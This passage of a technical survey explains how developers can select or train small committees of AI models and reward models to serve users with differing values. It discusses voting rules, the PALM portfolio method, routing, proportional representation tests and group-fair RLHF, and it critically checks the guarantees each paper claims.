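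However, the condition on the data is strict, because every user must prefer all five tones at one level of caution to all five at the next, or the reverse. If even one user would accept slightly less caution for a better tone, the developer must merge the two families. If that happens between every two neighbouring levels, all 100 models are in one family and 2^w is about 10³⁰. A polynomial-time algorithm by Cornaz, Galand and Spanjaard finds the width and the families, so the developer can check them before relying on the method.

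It is often more realistic to expect a pool that is single-crossing except for a few odd models. Elkind and colleagues report that Misra and coauthors found algorithms for this case in 2017. One method tries every subset of the odd models as fixed members of the committee. For each subset, the developer caps each user's misrepresentation by every other model at their misrepresentation by their favourite fixed member, then runs the line algorithm to fill the remaining places. With five odd models, this takes 32 runs of a few milliseconds each.

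Odd users are harder to deal with. The developer can try every way of assigning a model to each of them, each time fixing those models as committee members and running the line algorithm for everyone else. With 100 candidates, three odd users require a million runs, which take about an hour, while five require ten billion, which take about a year. Leaving these users out of the selection takes much less computation, and five people out of 1,000 can change the average satisfaction only slightly.

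### Choosing from incomplete or noisy answers

The methods so far assume a full table of satisfaction scores. Lindeboom and colleagues studied the case where voters judge only some candidates, or sometimes give the wrong answer. Their application is Polis, an online platform where participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The statements are the candidates, and a committee's score is the share of participants who approve of at least one statement in it.

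The first difficulty is that the developer needs to know how much the models' supporters overlap. If two models each have 50% approval, together they might satisfy every user, or only half of them if the same users approve of both. The developer can learn this only from users who have judged both models. So if all the questions have to be fixed in advance, the number needed grows at least with the square of the number of candidates.

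Asking voters in rounds is more efficient. In each round, the algorithm of Lindeboom and colleagues divides the unselected candidates into small sets and adds the current committee to every set, which is necessary to tell which voters already have a representative. It shows each set to a random sample of voters, estimates how many new voters each candidate would satisfy, and adds the candidate with the highest estimate to the committee.

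Lindeboom and colleagues state that this comes arbitrarily close to the 63% guarantee, and that the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of candidates and doesn't depend on the number of voters. That can't be true of every electorate. If eight people in a million each approve of a different model and nobody else approves of anything, samples of a few hundred will almost certainly miss all eight. The proof treats the sampling error as a number of voters in one step and as a share of voters in another.

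The same reasoning gives a weaker guarantee, in percentage points. With 1,000 candidates and a committee of eight, samples of about 63,000 voters per set would make every estimate accurate to within one point, with 95% confidence. Sampling error could then lower the guaranteed coverage by about ten points. This guarantee requires too many voters to be much use, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

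The experiments used 18 Polis discussions, in which participants had seen an average of 18% of the statements. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that the researchers counted every missing or neutral vote as a disapproval, which gives the lowest coverage consistent with the votes. They also removed statements that more than half of the voters approved of, because these made the problem too easy. They added 100 synthetic elections with 1,000 voters and 400 candidates each, and chose committees of eight.

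With complete answers, the greedy algorithm and local search each satisfied about 80% of voters on average. On the Polis data, the better of the two scored 6.3% higher than taking the eight most popular statements. The next table shows how much of the complete-information score remained when voters saw random sets of 20 candidates or when each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Answers collected | No errors | 10% errors |
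|---|---|---|
| One set of 20 per voter, on average | 85–95% | 70–80% |
| Five sets of 20 per voter, on average | about 95% (local search, Polis) | 85–95% |
| All candidates | 100% | 95–97% |

The small loss from errors is surprising, because flipping 10% of all answers leaves more false approvals than true ones when only about 9% of the possible votes were approvals, as in the completed Polis data. Independent errors add roughly the same number of false supporters to every candidate, so the very popular candidates still stand out. A developer's errors may do more harm, because an AI judge might consistently underrate responses that a minority likes, and collecting more answers from that judge wouldn't remove the bias.

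In theory, a developer can correct random errors by repeating every question and taking the majority answer. For one Polis discussion about Uber, with 197 statements and 1,921 voters, Lindeboom and colleagues' bound gives 32 repetitions. People asked the same question 32 times will mostly repeat their earlier answers, so the developer would do better to compare the models on different prompts.

For a pool of 20 to 100 models, these results suggest that one set of 20 yes-or-no judgments per user could be enough for a good first selection. The developer would have to collect them in rounds, with one round for each place on the committee. Rankings could also be short, since Skowron and colleagues found that their algorithms worked very well when voters ranked only their top few candidates, usually at least three.

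### What single-crossing preferences still add

Exact algorithms for single-crossing preferences are most useful when the pool is very large. Suppose a developer fits a personal reward model to each of 10,000 users, treats every model as a candidate and wants to keep 50. The line algorithm would take about five billion steps, which run in seconds, while the integer program would have 100 million x variables. The greedy algorithm takes about as many steps as the line algorithm but might not find the best committee, so there is no reason to use it when preferences are single-crossing.

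An exact answer is also easier to defend, because nobody can find a committee with a higher score. Skowron and colleagues point out that if an election authority uses an approximate method, a losing party might find a better committee and dispute the result. They suggest either making the algorithm itself the official rule or publishing the votes and accepting any better committee submitted by a deadline. A developer could similarly publish an anonymised satisfaction table and accept any better committee submitted by a deadline.

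The other benefit is that each model serves an unbroken block of users. Skowron and colleagues consider this desirable in itself, since a representative can act for a group more easily when its members have similar views. Unbroken blocks also make the committee easier to explain. In the five-user example, A serves users who put a weight of 0.4 or less on helpfulness, and D serves the rest.

Blocks also make it quicker to match new users to models. With ten models in order along the line, a new user first compares the fifth with the sixth. If they prefer the fifth, their favourite must be among the first five, because users switch from preferring the fifth to preferring the sixth exactly where the two models' blocks meet. Four comparisons are always enough to find the favourite, compared with nine without the structure.

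These advantages come from the users' preferences, so even a greedy committee has them when preferences are single-crossing. Otherwise, a developer can still order the users by some meaningful trait, such as caution, and require each model to serve a block of consecutive users. A version of the line algorithm that lets any model serve any block finds the best such arrangement in O(nmk) time, whatever the preferences. The developer can then compare this arrangement's score with that of the best unrestricted committee to see how much satisfaction users would lose under the simpler arrangement.

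## Training a few policies to cover a continuous range of values

The methods so far choose from existing models. A developer who plans to train new policies has no fixed list to choose from, because users can weigh values in infinitely many ways and each weighting could have its own policy. Kim and colleagues propose PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), an algorithm that looks for a small set of policies, called a portfolio. For every weighting, the portfolio should contain a policy that performs nearly as well as one trained for that weighting.

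A user's satisfaction with a policy is again the weighted sum of the policy's average scores, optionally minus the usual drift penalty. The developer supplies a training method that returns the best policy it can find for a given list of weights. Each call may require a full fine-tuning run, so PALM is designed to make few calls.

### A grid, a lazy search and pruning

PALM first replaces the continuous range of weightings with a finite grid. Even spacing works badly when a weight is close to zero. If the points are 0.1 apart, a user who puts 0.05 on harmlessness must use either 0.1, which doubles the weight, or zero, which removes it. PALM therefore spaces the points mostly by ratio. It sets the largest weight to 1, lets each of the others be 0, α, α(1 + μ₀), α(1 + μ₀)² and so on up to 1, and rescales every list so that it sums to one. With α = 0.01 and μ₀ = 0.1, each weight has 51 possible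 settings before rescaling, which gives 101 grid points for two values and 515,201 for four.

Training a policy for every grid point would give a good portfolio but take far too many training runs. PALM's lazy search therefore keeps two numbers for each point: the satisfaction from the best policy trained so far, and an upper limit on the satisfaction that any policy could give. It skips training for points where the two numbers are close enough. Among the remaining points, it trains a policy for the one with the largest gap between the two numbers, then updates both numbers at every point.

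The upper limit comes mainly from convexity. Satisfaction with a fixed policy is linear in the weights, and the best achievable satisfaction is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. Its value at a blend of two weightings is therefore at most the same blend of its values at each.

Suppose training for harmlessness alone gives a policy that scores 0 on helpfulness and 10 on harmlessness, and training for helpfulness alone gives the reverse. A user who weighs the two equally gets 5 from either policy, while the upper limit is 10, so PALM trains a policy for that user. Say the new policy scores 7 on both values. By convexity, no policy can then give more than 10 − 6t to a user whose weight t on helpfulness is between 0 and 0.5. The largest percentage shortfall is at t = 0.3, where the best trained policy gives 7 and the limit is 8.2. Since 7 is 85% of 8.2 and the other half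 of the range is symmetric, three training runs are enough to show that every user has a policy within 15% of the best possible one.

PALM also has two cruder limits, based on how much satisfaction can change between nearby weightings.

PALM then prunes policies that the others make redundant. It lists the grid points that each policy serves within a second tolerance, and uses a greedy algorithm to find a few policies that together serve every point. In the example, a tolerance of 15% requires all three policies. At 30%, the policy that scores 7 on both values is enough, because 7 is within 30% of 10, the most anyone could get.

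### How much the guarantee promises

PALM's main theorem takes two settings, μ and α. For every weighting of d values, it guarantees that some policy in the portfolio gives satisfaction of at least

(1 − 2μ) × best possible − (3dαR + 2μF).

R is the largest total that any policy's average rewards can reach, ignoring signs, and F is the largest possible drift penalty. "Best possible" means the best that a perfect training method could find, and any shortfall in the real method adds to the loss. The portfolio contains at most

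d × (2 + (6/μ) ln(1/α))^(d−1)

policies. With μ = 0.3 and α = 0.01, this is about 188 policies for two values and 3.3 million for four. The grid itself is smaller than that, since μ₀ is a third of μ in the theorem, but it also grows exponentially with the number of values.

The theorem guarantees little with these settings. It guarantees 40% of the best possible satisfaction, minus the second term. One line of the proof gives a better figure, 70%, but subtracting the second term can still remove most of that. Suppose there are four rewards between 0 and 1, no drift penalty, and no policy whose average rewards add up to more than 2. The second term is then 0.24. A user who weighs the four rewards equally can get a satisfaction of at most 0.5, and 40% of that is 0.2, so the theorem as stated guarantees this user nothing. Using the 70% figure, the guarantee is 0.35 minus 0.24, or 0.11.

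### What the experiments found

In the experiments, a few policies were enough. The table shows the largest portfolio Kim and colleagues report for each task. The shortfall is the largest percentage loss on any of the test weightings, compared with a policy made for that weighting.

| Task | Values | Grid points | Policies tried | Policies kept | Worst shortfall | Worst shortfall, evenly spaced weights |
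|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Safety Alignment | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Helpful Assistants | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | under 0.01% | 1.0% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

The two middle tasks used a method that blends single-value models while generating text, so they needed no new training for each weighting. HelpSteer, a dataset of prompts for testing helpfulness, is the most informative case because each policy there required a separate fine-tuning run of a three-billion-parameter model. PALM needed less than 0.1% of the runs in the full grid.

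The theorem can't explain this success. The largest HelpSteer portfolio used α = 0.09, so with four values the theorem allows a loss of 0.72R from the grid alone, plus 40% of the best possible satisfaction. Because the best possible satisfaction can't exceed R, these losses add up to more than all of it, and the theorem guarantees nothing here. The lazy search does provide some assurance. Before pruning, it certified that the policies were within 12% plus 0.03 points of the upper limit at every grid point, provided that training was close to optimal and that Kim and colleagues' estimate of R from sample responses was accurate.

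The comparison with evenly spaced weights also slightly favours PALM, because PALM trained 11 or 12 policies and kept the most useful, while the evenly spaced portfolio trained five and kept them all. When Kim and colleagues ran the same search and pruning on an evenly spaced grid, with about as many training runs, the worst shortfall was 9.8%. So more than half of the improvement from 14.6% to 6.8% came from the search and pruning, and the rest from the shape of the grid.

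One example suggests why it helps to look at what policies do before choosing more weights. On Safety Alignment, Kim and colleagues asked models whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The model with equal weights on its two rewards and the model trained purely for safety gave almost the same answer, that it was not wrong. PALM's third policy, with weights of about 0.7 and 0.3, answered that it generally was. This is only one prompt, but a developer who had spaced the weights evenly would have trained two models that answered it almost identically.

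### Nineteen rewards that behave like four

The reward model used for HelpSteer gives 19 scores. Kim and colleagues excluded two of them, verbosity and complexity, then compared all 2,380 ways of choosing four of the other 17 and picked the four that overlapped least: coherence, safety, code readability and a score called Prometheus. They built the portfolios using only these four scores, but tested them on users who could care about any of the 19.

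The portfolios lost only a moderate amount of quality. With three policies, the worst shortfall rose from 14.2% to 16.7% and the average from 2.9% to 3.5%. With two, the worst rose from 17.6% to 20.6%. The loss was probably moderate because the scores are correlated. If responses that score well on one reward also tend to score well on another, a policy trained for the first also serves users who care about the second, and a weighted sum of 19 scores ranks the policies in much the same way as some weighted sum of four.

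The test was easier than it sounds. Half of its 100 weightings came from the four-value test, so the average shortfall on the new ones was about 4.1%. Forty of the 50 new weightings were uniform random draws, in which the most important of the 19 values averages only about 19% of the weight, so they provide little evidence about someone who cares almost entirely about one of the 15 omitted rewards. All 19 scores also come from one reward model and may be more alike than real users' values.

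Correlated rewards therefore reduce the training a committee needs, but they don't make users' preferences single-crossing. Four effective values still leave three weights free to vary, which is more than enough to allow majority cycles.

When there are many rewards and they are not correlated, PALM can instead assume that each user cares about only a few. With the earlier settings, a grid for 19 values has about 10³² points. If no user cares about more than two of the 19, a grid for each of the 171 pairs is enough, and these grids have about 17,000 points in total.

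### Possible users and actual users

PALM treats every weighting as equally important, whether or not any user holds it, while the Chamberlin-Courant rule counts only the users who exist. In the five-user example, the rule picks A and D. None of the five users has t = 0.5, but a user who did would get 5 from either model, compared with 6.5 from B or C, which is only 77% of the best available in the pool. Three other pairs (A with C, B with C, and B with D) give at least 80% of the best available at every weighting, so all three are better than A and D by PALM's criterion.

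PALM's approach suits a developer who has no data on users yet, or expects them to change. It also resembles the version of the rule that minimises the worst-off user's loss, with each user's loss measured against their own best possible policy. However, one of its policies may serve a weighting that nobody holds. The portfolio's guarantee also covers only non-negative weights on the values the developer listed, so if humour is one of those values, the guarantee doesn't extend to a user who dislikes it.

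A developer can combine the two approaches by using PALM's lazy search to decide which policies to train, then skipping the pruning step and applying the Chamberlin-Courant rule to the results with real users' weights. The 12 policies from a HelpSteer search give only 792 possible committees of five, so a computer can check them all almost instantly.

### Committees in reinforcement learning

Robotics has a similar problem, with tasks in place of users. *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (Ge, Lanier and colleagues, 2025) values a committee at its best member for each task, as the Chamberlin-Courant rule does for each voter. It maximises the share of tasks for which that member is nearly optimal, so the objective works like approval voting. Suppose a simulated robot has to run at a speed of 10, 12, 20, 22 or 100, and succeeds if it comes within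 1 of the target. Two policies, for speeds of 11 and 21, handle four of the five tasks. Training one of them on the fifth task as well would spoil its performance on the tasks it already handles.

A training run took about 40 hours on one graphics processor, so Ge and colleagues first group the tasks by their descriptions, then train one policy per group. Grouping is hard in theory because, when the descriptions have many dimensions, even finding one point close to as many tasks as possible has no good polynomial-time approximation unless P equals NP. With few dimensions, their algorithm comes close to the familiar 63% guarantee. In practice, after brief further training, three policies reached a 60% success rate on unfamiliar robot-arm tasks, compared with 44% for the best alternative.

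They also found that a larger committee can do worse. Once there are enough groups to cover the training tasks, adding another leaves each policy with fewer tasks to learn from, so the policies perform less well on new tasks. When the candidate reward models are already trained, adding one to the committee never lowers the Chamberlin-Courant score, but the score may fall if a developer divides a fixed set of users' comparisons among more reward models.

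Portfolios can also help when only one policy will be deployed. In a public health programme, for example, one policy decides which mothers get a phone call from a health worker, and officials may disagree about how to balance different groups' interests. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, consider a family of welfare measures controlled by a number p. At p = 1 the measure is the average benefit, at p = 0 it is the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the benefit of the worst-off group. Their algorithm trains a policy for a very low p, finds how far p can rise before that policy falls below a chosen percentage of the optimum, trains another policy at that value, and repeats the process up to p = 1.

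The number of policies it needs depends on that percentage and on the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, but not on the number of groups. For a maternal health programme in India, one policy achieved at least 92% of the optimum for every p tested, and two achieved 98%. In a simulation of disaster relief, one policy achieved 71% and two achieved 90%. Officials still have to pick one of these policies for everybody, whereas a Chamberlin-Courant committee can give users who disagree different members.

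### Prompted agents that stand in for people

The closest match to the Chamberlin-Courant objective comes from research on simulating people. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations*, want a small set of chatbot "agents" that behave like the members of a population, for example so that trainee teachers can practise on realistic students. They choose the set that minimises

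(1/n) Σₕ min { dist(h, l) : l ∈ L },

where n is the number of people, L is the set of agents, and dist(h, l) measures how differently person h and agent l respond to the same tasks. This is the Chamberlin-Courant rule with distance as misrepresentation.

An agent here is a language model with a few people's answers in its prompt as examples. It needs no training, but there are far too many possible agents to test, about 166 million with 50 students, 20 questions and three examples per prompt. Nguyen and colleagues' simplest solution is to build one agent from each person's own answers, then choose among these 50 with the greedy algorithm. Their guarantee for this method is the usual 63% minus two losses, one for considering only agents that imitate a real person and one for imitating that person imperfectly. A developer who trains a personal reward model for every user and then selects a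 few faces the same two losses.

Ten agents built on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 were tested on 20 new maths questions. On average, a student's record of right and wrong answers differed from the nearest agent's on 30% of questions, compared with 36% for ten randomly chosen agents. Each student's nearest agent is chosen using the same 20 answers that are scored, so chance makes all the figures look better, including those for random agents. The six-point gap is therefore better evidence than the 30% itself. The method also beat the alternatives on political survey answers from 500 Americans and on descriptions of paintings, although the 100 "annotators" for the paintings were language models.

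A set of agents can match a population's totals without representing anyone in it. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) selects and weights agents so that their combined answers reproduce the percentages in a survey, an aim closer to pairwise calibration than to the Chamberlin-Courant rule. Suppose half of a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. Two equally weighted agents, one answering yes then no and the other no then yes, reproduce the 50% totals, but each disagrees with every person on one of the two questions. Such agents are suitable for estimating survey results, but not for giving users a model that suits them.

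### Getting users to the right member

All these objectives assume that each user gets the committee member that suits them best, so the developer has to make sure that they do. The simplest way is to let users choose. Ge and colleagues suggest showing several responses when the members disagree, and Kim and colleagues suggest a menu of presets with sample responses. A menu is easier to use than a set of sliders, because people can't easily tell how a weight of 0.75 on helpfulness will affect a chatbot's behaviour.

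People who try the options mostly make mistakes when the options satisfy them about equally, so those mistakes reduce their satisfaction only slightly. Suppose the five users try both A and D, then choose between them with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on their satisfaction scores. The user at t = 0.4, who gets 6 from A and 4 from D, picks D about 12% of the time. The others almost never pick their worse option, and the expected total satisfaction falls only from 42 to 41.7.

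An automatic router can make worse mistakes, because it may send even users with strong preferences to the wrong model. If its error rate is the same for every user, A and D stop being the best pair when that rate reaches about 17%, and above 27% B alone does better than the two together. A developer should therefore estimate the router's error rate before choosing the committee, and prefer less specialised models if the rate is high.

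In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much routing could help in practice. They fitted a model of users' tastes to about 115,000 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), then used it to predict how often a router's choice among ten chatbots would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single chatbot. A rate of 50% would mean no gain.

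| What the router knows | Sees the ten answers before choosing | Chooses before any answer exists |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 54% | 50% |
| The user | – | 55% with known tastes, 53% with tastes learned from 40 choices |
| Both | 65% | 54% with tastes learned from 40 choices |

The router that did best had to generate all ten answers and discard nine. Choosing in advance, using tastes learned from 40 comparisons, achieved only a quarter of that router's gain in satisfaction. One reason is that two answers from the same chatbot to the same prompt varied randomly in value, by about as much as the advantage that routing is meant to exploit. A developer who assigns each user to one committee member should expect gains nearer to 53% or 55% than 65%, at least with chatbots like these, which nobody had trained to suit different tastes.

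These predictions come from a statistical model and rest on the assumption that people's tastes differ in lasting ways and that past choices reveal those differences. Eldagla and colleagues did not find reliable personal preferences in PRISM and Community Alignment, which is a reason to suspect that the real gains are smaller.

The gap between what a pool offers and what users receive is even wider for routers designed to get correct answers. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested eight small models on four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the best model answered 65.7% of questions correctly, and at least one of the eight was right on 93.7%. The best router that saw only the question gained 2.6 of those 28 points. Across the four benchmarks, such routers recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the possible gain. Matching users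 should be easier than matching questions if a person's tastes stay the same across prompts, because the router can then learn from earlier choices. In both cases, though, a score that assumes the best match every time is an upper limit on what users receive.

The developer's own incentives can lower satisfaction further. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) shows that a provider that routes requests to minimise its costs may pick the cheaper model when the user would prefer the more successful one. But cost and satisfaction need not conflict. In a small experiment with three users, *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) found that a router that learned each user's preferences separately cost less than one that pooled them, while keeping satisfaction above the required level.

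A developer might also get much of the benefit without a committee. Fradkin and colleagues described each user's tastes in the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked it to follow them. On 100 prompts, this steered version beat the original 68% of the time, slightly more often than the router that chose among all ten chatbots' answers. The value users place on links accounted for 42% of the steered version's improvement over a fresh unsteered answer. Choosing among the original and steered answers of six chatbots did better still, at 77%. Steered versions are therefore worth including as candidates, especially as they need no training. A committee of separately trained policies should have to beat the best of them.

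## What groups of users are guaranteed, and what other rules guarantee

The Chamberlin-Courant rule maximises a total, which can be high even when a group of users gets nothing. With approval ballots, however, the rule protects every group above a certain size whose members agree on a model.

### Justified representation

If a developer keeps k models for n users, each model serves n/k users on average, so a group of that size has a reasonable claim to a model of its own. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, turned this claim into a test. A committee fails if at least n/k users all approve of the same model but none of them approves of any model on the committee. Otherwise, it provides justified representation. With 1,000 users and ten places, a committee passes if every excluded model has fewer than 100 supporters who are left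 without a model they approve of. Huang, Kehne and Yang (2026), in *Proportionality from Low-Dimensional Approval Data*, suggest this kind of test as a standard for choosing sets of AI models that cover a diverse population.

The best committee under the approval version of the Chamberlin-Courant rule always passes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users approve of no committee member but all approve of the same excluded model. At most 900 users then have a member they approve of. Any user who approves of only one member depends on that member for representation. No user depends on more than one member, so the ten members have at most 900 dependent users between them, and at least one member has no more than 90. Replacing that member with the excluded model would take representation from at most 90 users and give it to at least 100, so the original committee was not the best.

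This argument uses only single swaps, so a developer who keeps swapping models until no swap helps also ends up with a committee that passes. Aziz and colleagues proved that the greedy algorithm also produces a committee that passes. If 100 users who agree on a model were still unserved at the end, each of the ten steps must have served at least 100 new users. All 1,000 users would then be served, so nobody could be left unserved. Choosing the most popular models can fail the test. If 51% of users approve of one set of ten models and 49% approve of another, the 51% get all ten places.

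The guarantee doesn't hold for numerical scores. Suppose there are 100 users and five places, and each user scores every model 0 except their own group's. Five groups of 15 users score their models 10, and a sixth group of 25 scores its model 5. Each small group's model adds 150 points to the total and the large group's adds only 125, so the small groups take all five places and a quarter of the users get nothing. If the developer rescaled the scores so that each user's favourite gets 1, the large group would win a place. A group's protection therefore depends on how the developer compares satisfaction between users.

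### When one good model is enough

Justified representation guarantees a group only one approved member, however large the group is. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, 100 voters elect a committee of three. Ninety-eight voters approve of both a and b, one approves only of c, and one approves only of d. A committee of a, c and d gives all 100 voters a member they approve of, while a committee of a, b and c does so for 99. The Chamberlin-Courant rule therefore chooses a, c and d, although c and d have only one supporter each.

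Aziz and colleagues also define a stronger test, extended justified representation. If at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve of the same ℓ candidates, at least one of them must approve of ℓ or more committee members. The 98 voters make up more than two thirds of the electorate, so the committee must include both a and b to pass. Of the rules they studied, only proportional approval voting always passes. This rule gives a committee one point for each voter's first approved member, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on.

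*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* has a less extreme example, in which 66 voters approve of a, b and c, 33 approve of d, and one approves of e. The table gives three scores for each of three possible committees.

| Committee | Total approvals | Voters with an approved member | Proportional approval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 198 | 66 | 121 |
| a, b, d | 165 | 99 | 132 |
| a, d, e | 100 | 100 | 100 |

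Each method has a different winner, and the Chamberlin-Courant rule picks a, d and e.

This would be a strange way to elect a parliament, but a chatbot can serve any number of users at once, so the 66 users who share model a are no worse off than the one user who has e to themselves. Faliszewski and colleagues similarly distinguish electing a parliament, which calls for proportional representation, from choosing a range of products, which calls for variety. A developer's menu of models is closer to a range of products. Numerical scores also take into account whether some users in a large group would be happier with a second model. In the example with 98 like-minded users, if 49 of them would each gain one point out of ten from b, adding b is worth 49 points, more than the ten that c's only supporter could lose.

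One model is not enough for a large group when the committee makes decisions that affect everyone. Suppose 98 users chose reward model a, one chose c and one chose d, and the three models have one vote each on whether the chatbot may discuss a topic with any user. Then c and d can outvote a. Chamberlin and Courant proposed weighting each model's vote by the number of users who chose it, which would prevent this because a's vote would count 98 times as much as c's.

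*What Do We Elect Committees For?* (Skowron, 2016) identifies which selection rule suits each way a committee might make decisions. In the simplest case, each voter cares about one issue and approves of the candidates who agree with them on it.

- If the committee decides by majority, the best committee is the one for which the most voters approve of more than half the members. In the example, a, b and c would satisfy 98 voters, while a, c and d would satisfy nobody, since every voter has two members against them.
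- If a randomly chosen member decides each issue, the best committee consists of the most widely approved candidates.
- If a proposal needs unanimous consent and voters care only about blocking proposals, the Chamberlin-Courant rule is optimal, because one friendly member is enough. It would therefore suit a panel of reward models in which any member can veto a response.

Skowron's simulations of majority voting were more favourable to the Chamberlin-Courant rule. With 500 voters and 500 candidates spread evenly along a line, a committee of 51 chosen by the greedy version treated voters more equally than the 51 candidates with the highest individual scores, and total satisfaction was about the same. On rankings from a public library of preference data, its total satisfaction was also higher. However, Skowron had to invent the issues the committees voted on, assuming that voters and candidates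 are less likely to support a proposal the further it is from their own position. Small committees can also do worse. In another of Skowron's examples, a third of the voters are left-wing, a third centrist and a third right-wing. A committee with one member from each camp makes decisions that voters agree with 58% of the time on average, compared with 67% for a committee of three centrists.

### Three rival methods

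Other methods for handling disagreement differ in what the developer keeps, what they optimise and what data they need.

| Method | What the developer keeps | Objective | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamberlin-Courant rule | k models | Highest total satisfaction, counting each user's best model | Each user's satisfaction with each model |
| Pairwise calibration | Several weighted reward models | The share of reward models preferring a response matches the share of people | Several judgments of each pair, from annotators who can be anonymous |
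| Pluralistic leaderboard | A ranking of models | No large group prefers an excluded model to all of the top k | A few selected comparisons from each user |
| Worst-off-group training | One policy | Highest reward for the group with the lowest reward | Comparisons that can be linked to annotators or groups |

### Matching the population's disagreements

Pairwise calibration, proposed by Halpern and colleagues, measures how well a weighted set of reward models reproduces disagreement among people. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, reward models with about 70% of the total weight should score it higher. The error is the average squared difference between these two shares.

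Random sampling shows why the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error. Suppose a developer could pick k people at random and copy their preferences exactly. The share of copies that prefer a response would differ from the population's share only by sampling error, and the expected squared difference would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 copies, this error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. With five, it is at most 0.05, or about 22 points.

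Developers can't copy people exactly, and finding a perfectly calibrated set from the population's shares is NP-hard even for a single prompt. Halpern and colleagues therefore train reward models one at a time, fitting each to the disagreement that the earlier ones failed to reproduce. They tested this on four datasets, using up to eight reward models built on Llama 3 8B. On all four, sets of two to four reward models beat an ideal single reward model that always sides with the majority. The gains levelled off at about six models.

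On two of the datasets, this benchmark is easy to beat. Two reward models with exactly opposite preferences would split evenly on every pair, without having learned anything about people. When a share p of annotators is in the majority, the benchmark's error exceeds this pair's error by

(1 − p)² − (p − ½)² = ¾ − p.

The useless pair therefore wins whenever majorities average less than 75%, as they did on MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%). The results are more informative on PersonalLLM (76%) and on summaries of Reddit posts (84%). Of these two, only the Reddit data contain human judgments, since PersonalLLM's come from model scores.

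A set of reward models can match the percentage of people who prefer each option in every pair and still miss a large group, because pairwise calibration ignores who made each judgment. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which 60% of people rank six options abcdef and 40% rank them in reverse. It then constructs ten rankings that together give the same percentages for every pair, but all put f fourth. Ten reward models with these rankings would be perfectly calibrated to the original population, yet none would rank f first, as 40% of the people do. Given each person's ranking, the Chamberlin-Courant rule would choose a and f as the best pair.

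### Fair leaderboards from a few comparisons

Haghtalab and colleagues want the top of a chatbot leaderboard to represent users with different tastes. Their test, local stability, resembles justified representation but uses rankings. A committee of k models passes if, for each excluded model, at most 1/k of users prefer it to every committee member. The earlier example with six groups fails because 25% of users prefer an excluded model to all five members, above the 20% limit.

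The algorithm fills the committee in rounds. The first round fills about half the places, the second about a quarter, and so on. Each round chooses models for the users whom earlier rounds served badly, and leaves at most about a quarter of those users badly served. The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k.

The proven guarantee is too weak for a small committee. With a committee of k models, it allows about 16/k of users, instead of 1/k, to prefer an excluded model to every model on the committee. With ten models, that limit is 160% of users, so it rules nothing out, and with 32 it is still half. When the algorithm produces a full ranking, the factor rises from 16 to about 64.

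The algorithm did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues gave each simulated user a ranking close to the average ranking in one of the 20 largest prompt categories in Arena data. When users' rankings were very close to these averages, the top four and top five models in an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test. With more variation, only the top five failed. The rankings from the new methods passed at every committee size. The simulation treats differences between types of prompt as lasting differences between people, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary leaderboard fails real groups of users.

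### Training one policy for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a single policy for whichever group it serves worst. It first sorts annotators into groups by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining each reward model on its own annotators, and repeating. Policy training then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the policy for that group. This resembles the worst-off version of the Chamberlin-Courant rule, but with one model instead of a committee and groups instead of individual users.

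The experiments used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with two different tastes. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when that group was outnumbered ten to one. The MaxMin policy beat the original model 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. An ordinary policy trained on equal numbers from both groups beat it 56% and 52% of the time. On two other pairs of tastes, MaxMin improved the result for the worse-served group by only about one point for one pair and three for the other. With 50 test prompts, differences this small could be due to chance.

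The method also has trouble with small groups, which most need its protection. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) point out in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin learns each group's reward model from that group's data alone. In their experiments, a minority had to supply about 20% of the data before the policy served it roughly as well as the majority. Their version learns features from everyone's data and fits only the weights separately for each group. On film reviews, with a minority supplying 1% of the data, it raised that group's score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 from training on the group's true preferences. On maths problems, it did better than MaxMin when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but worse at 15% and 20%.

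Other methods treat groups separately during training without focusing on the worst-off one. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) judge each response against past rewards from the same preference group. They report faster training and higher rewards than with the standard method. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that optimising rewards separately for each type of preference narrowed the gaps between groups.

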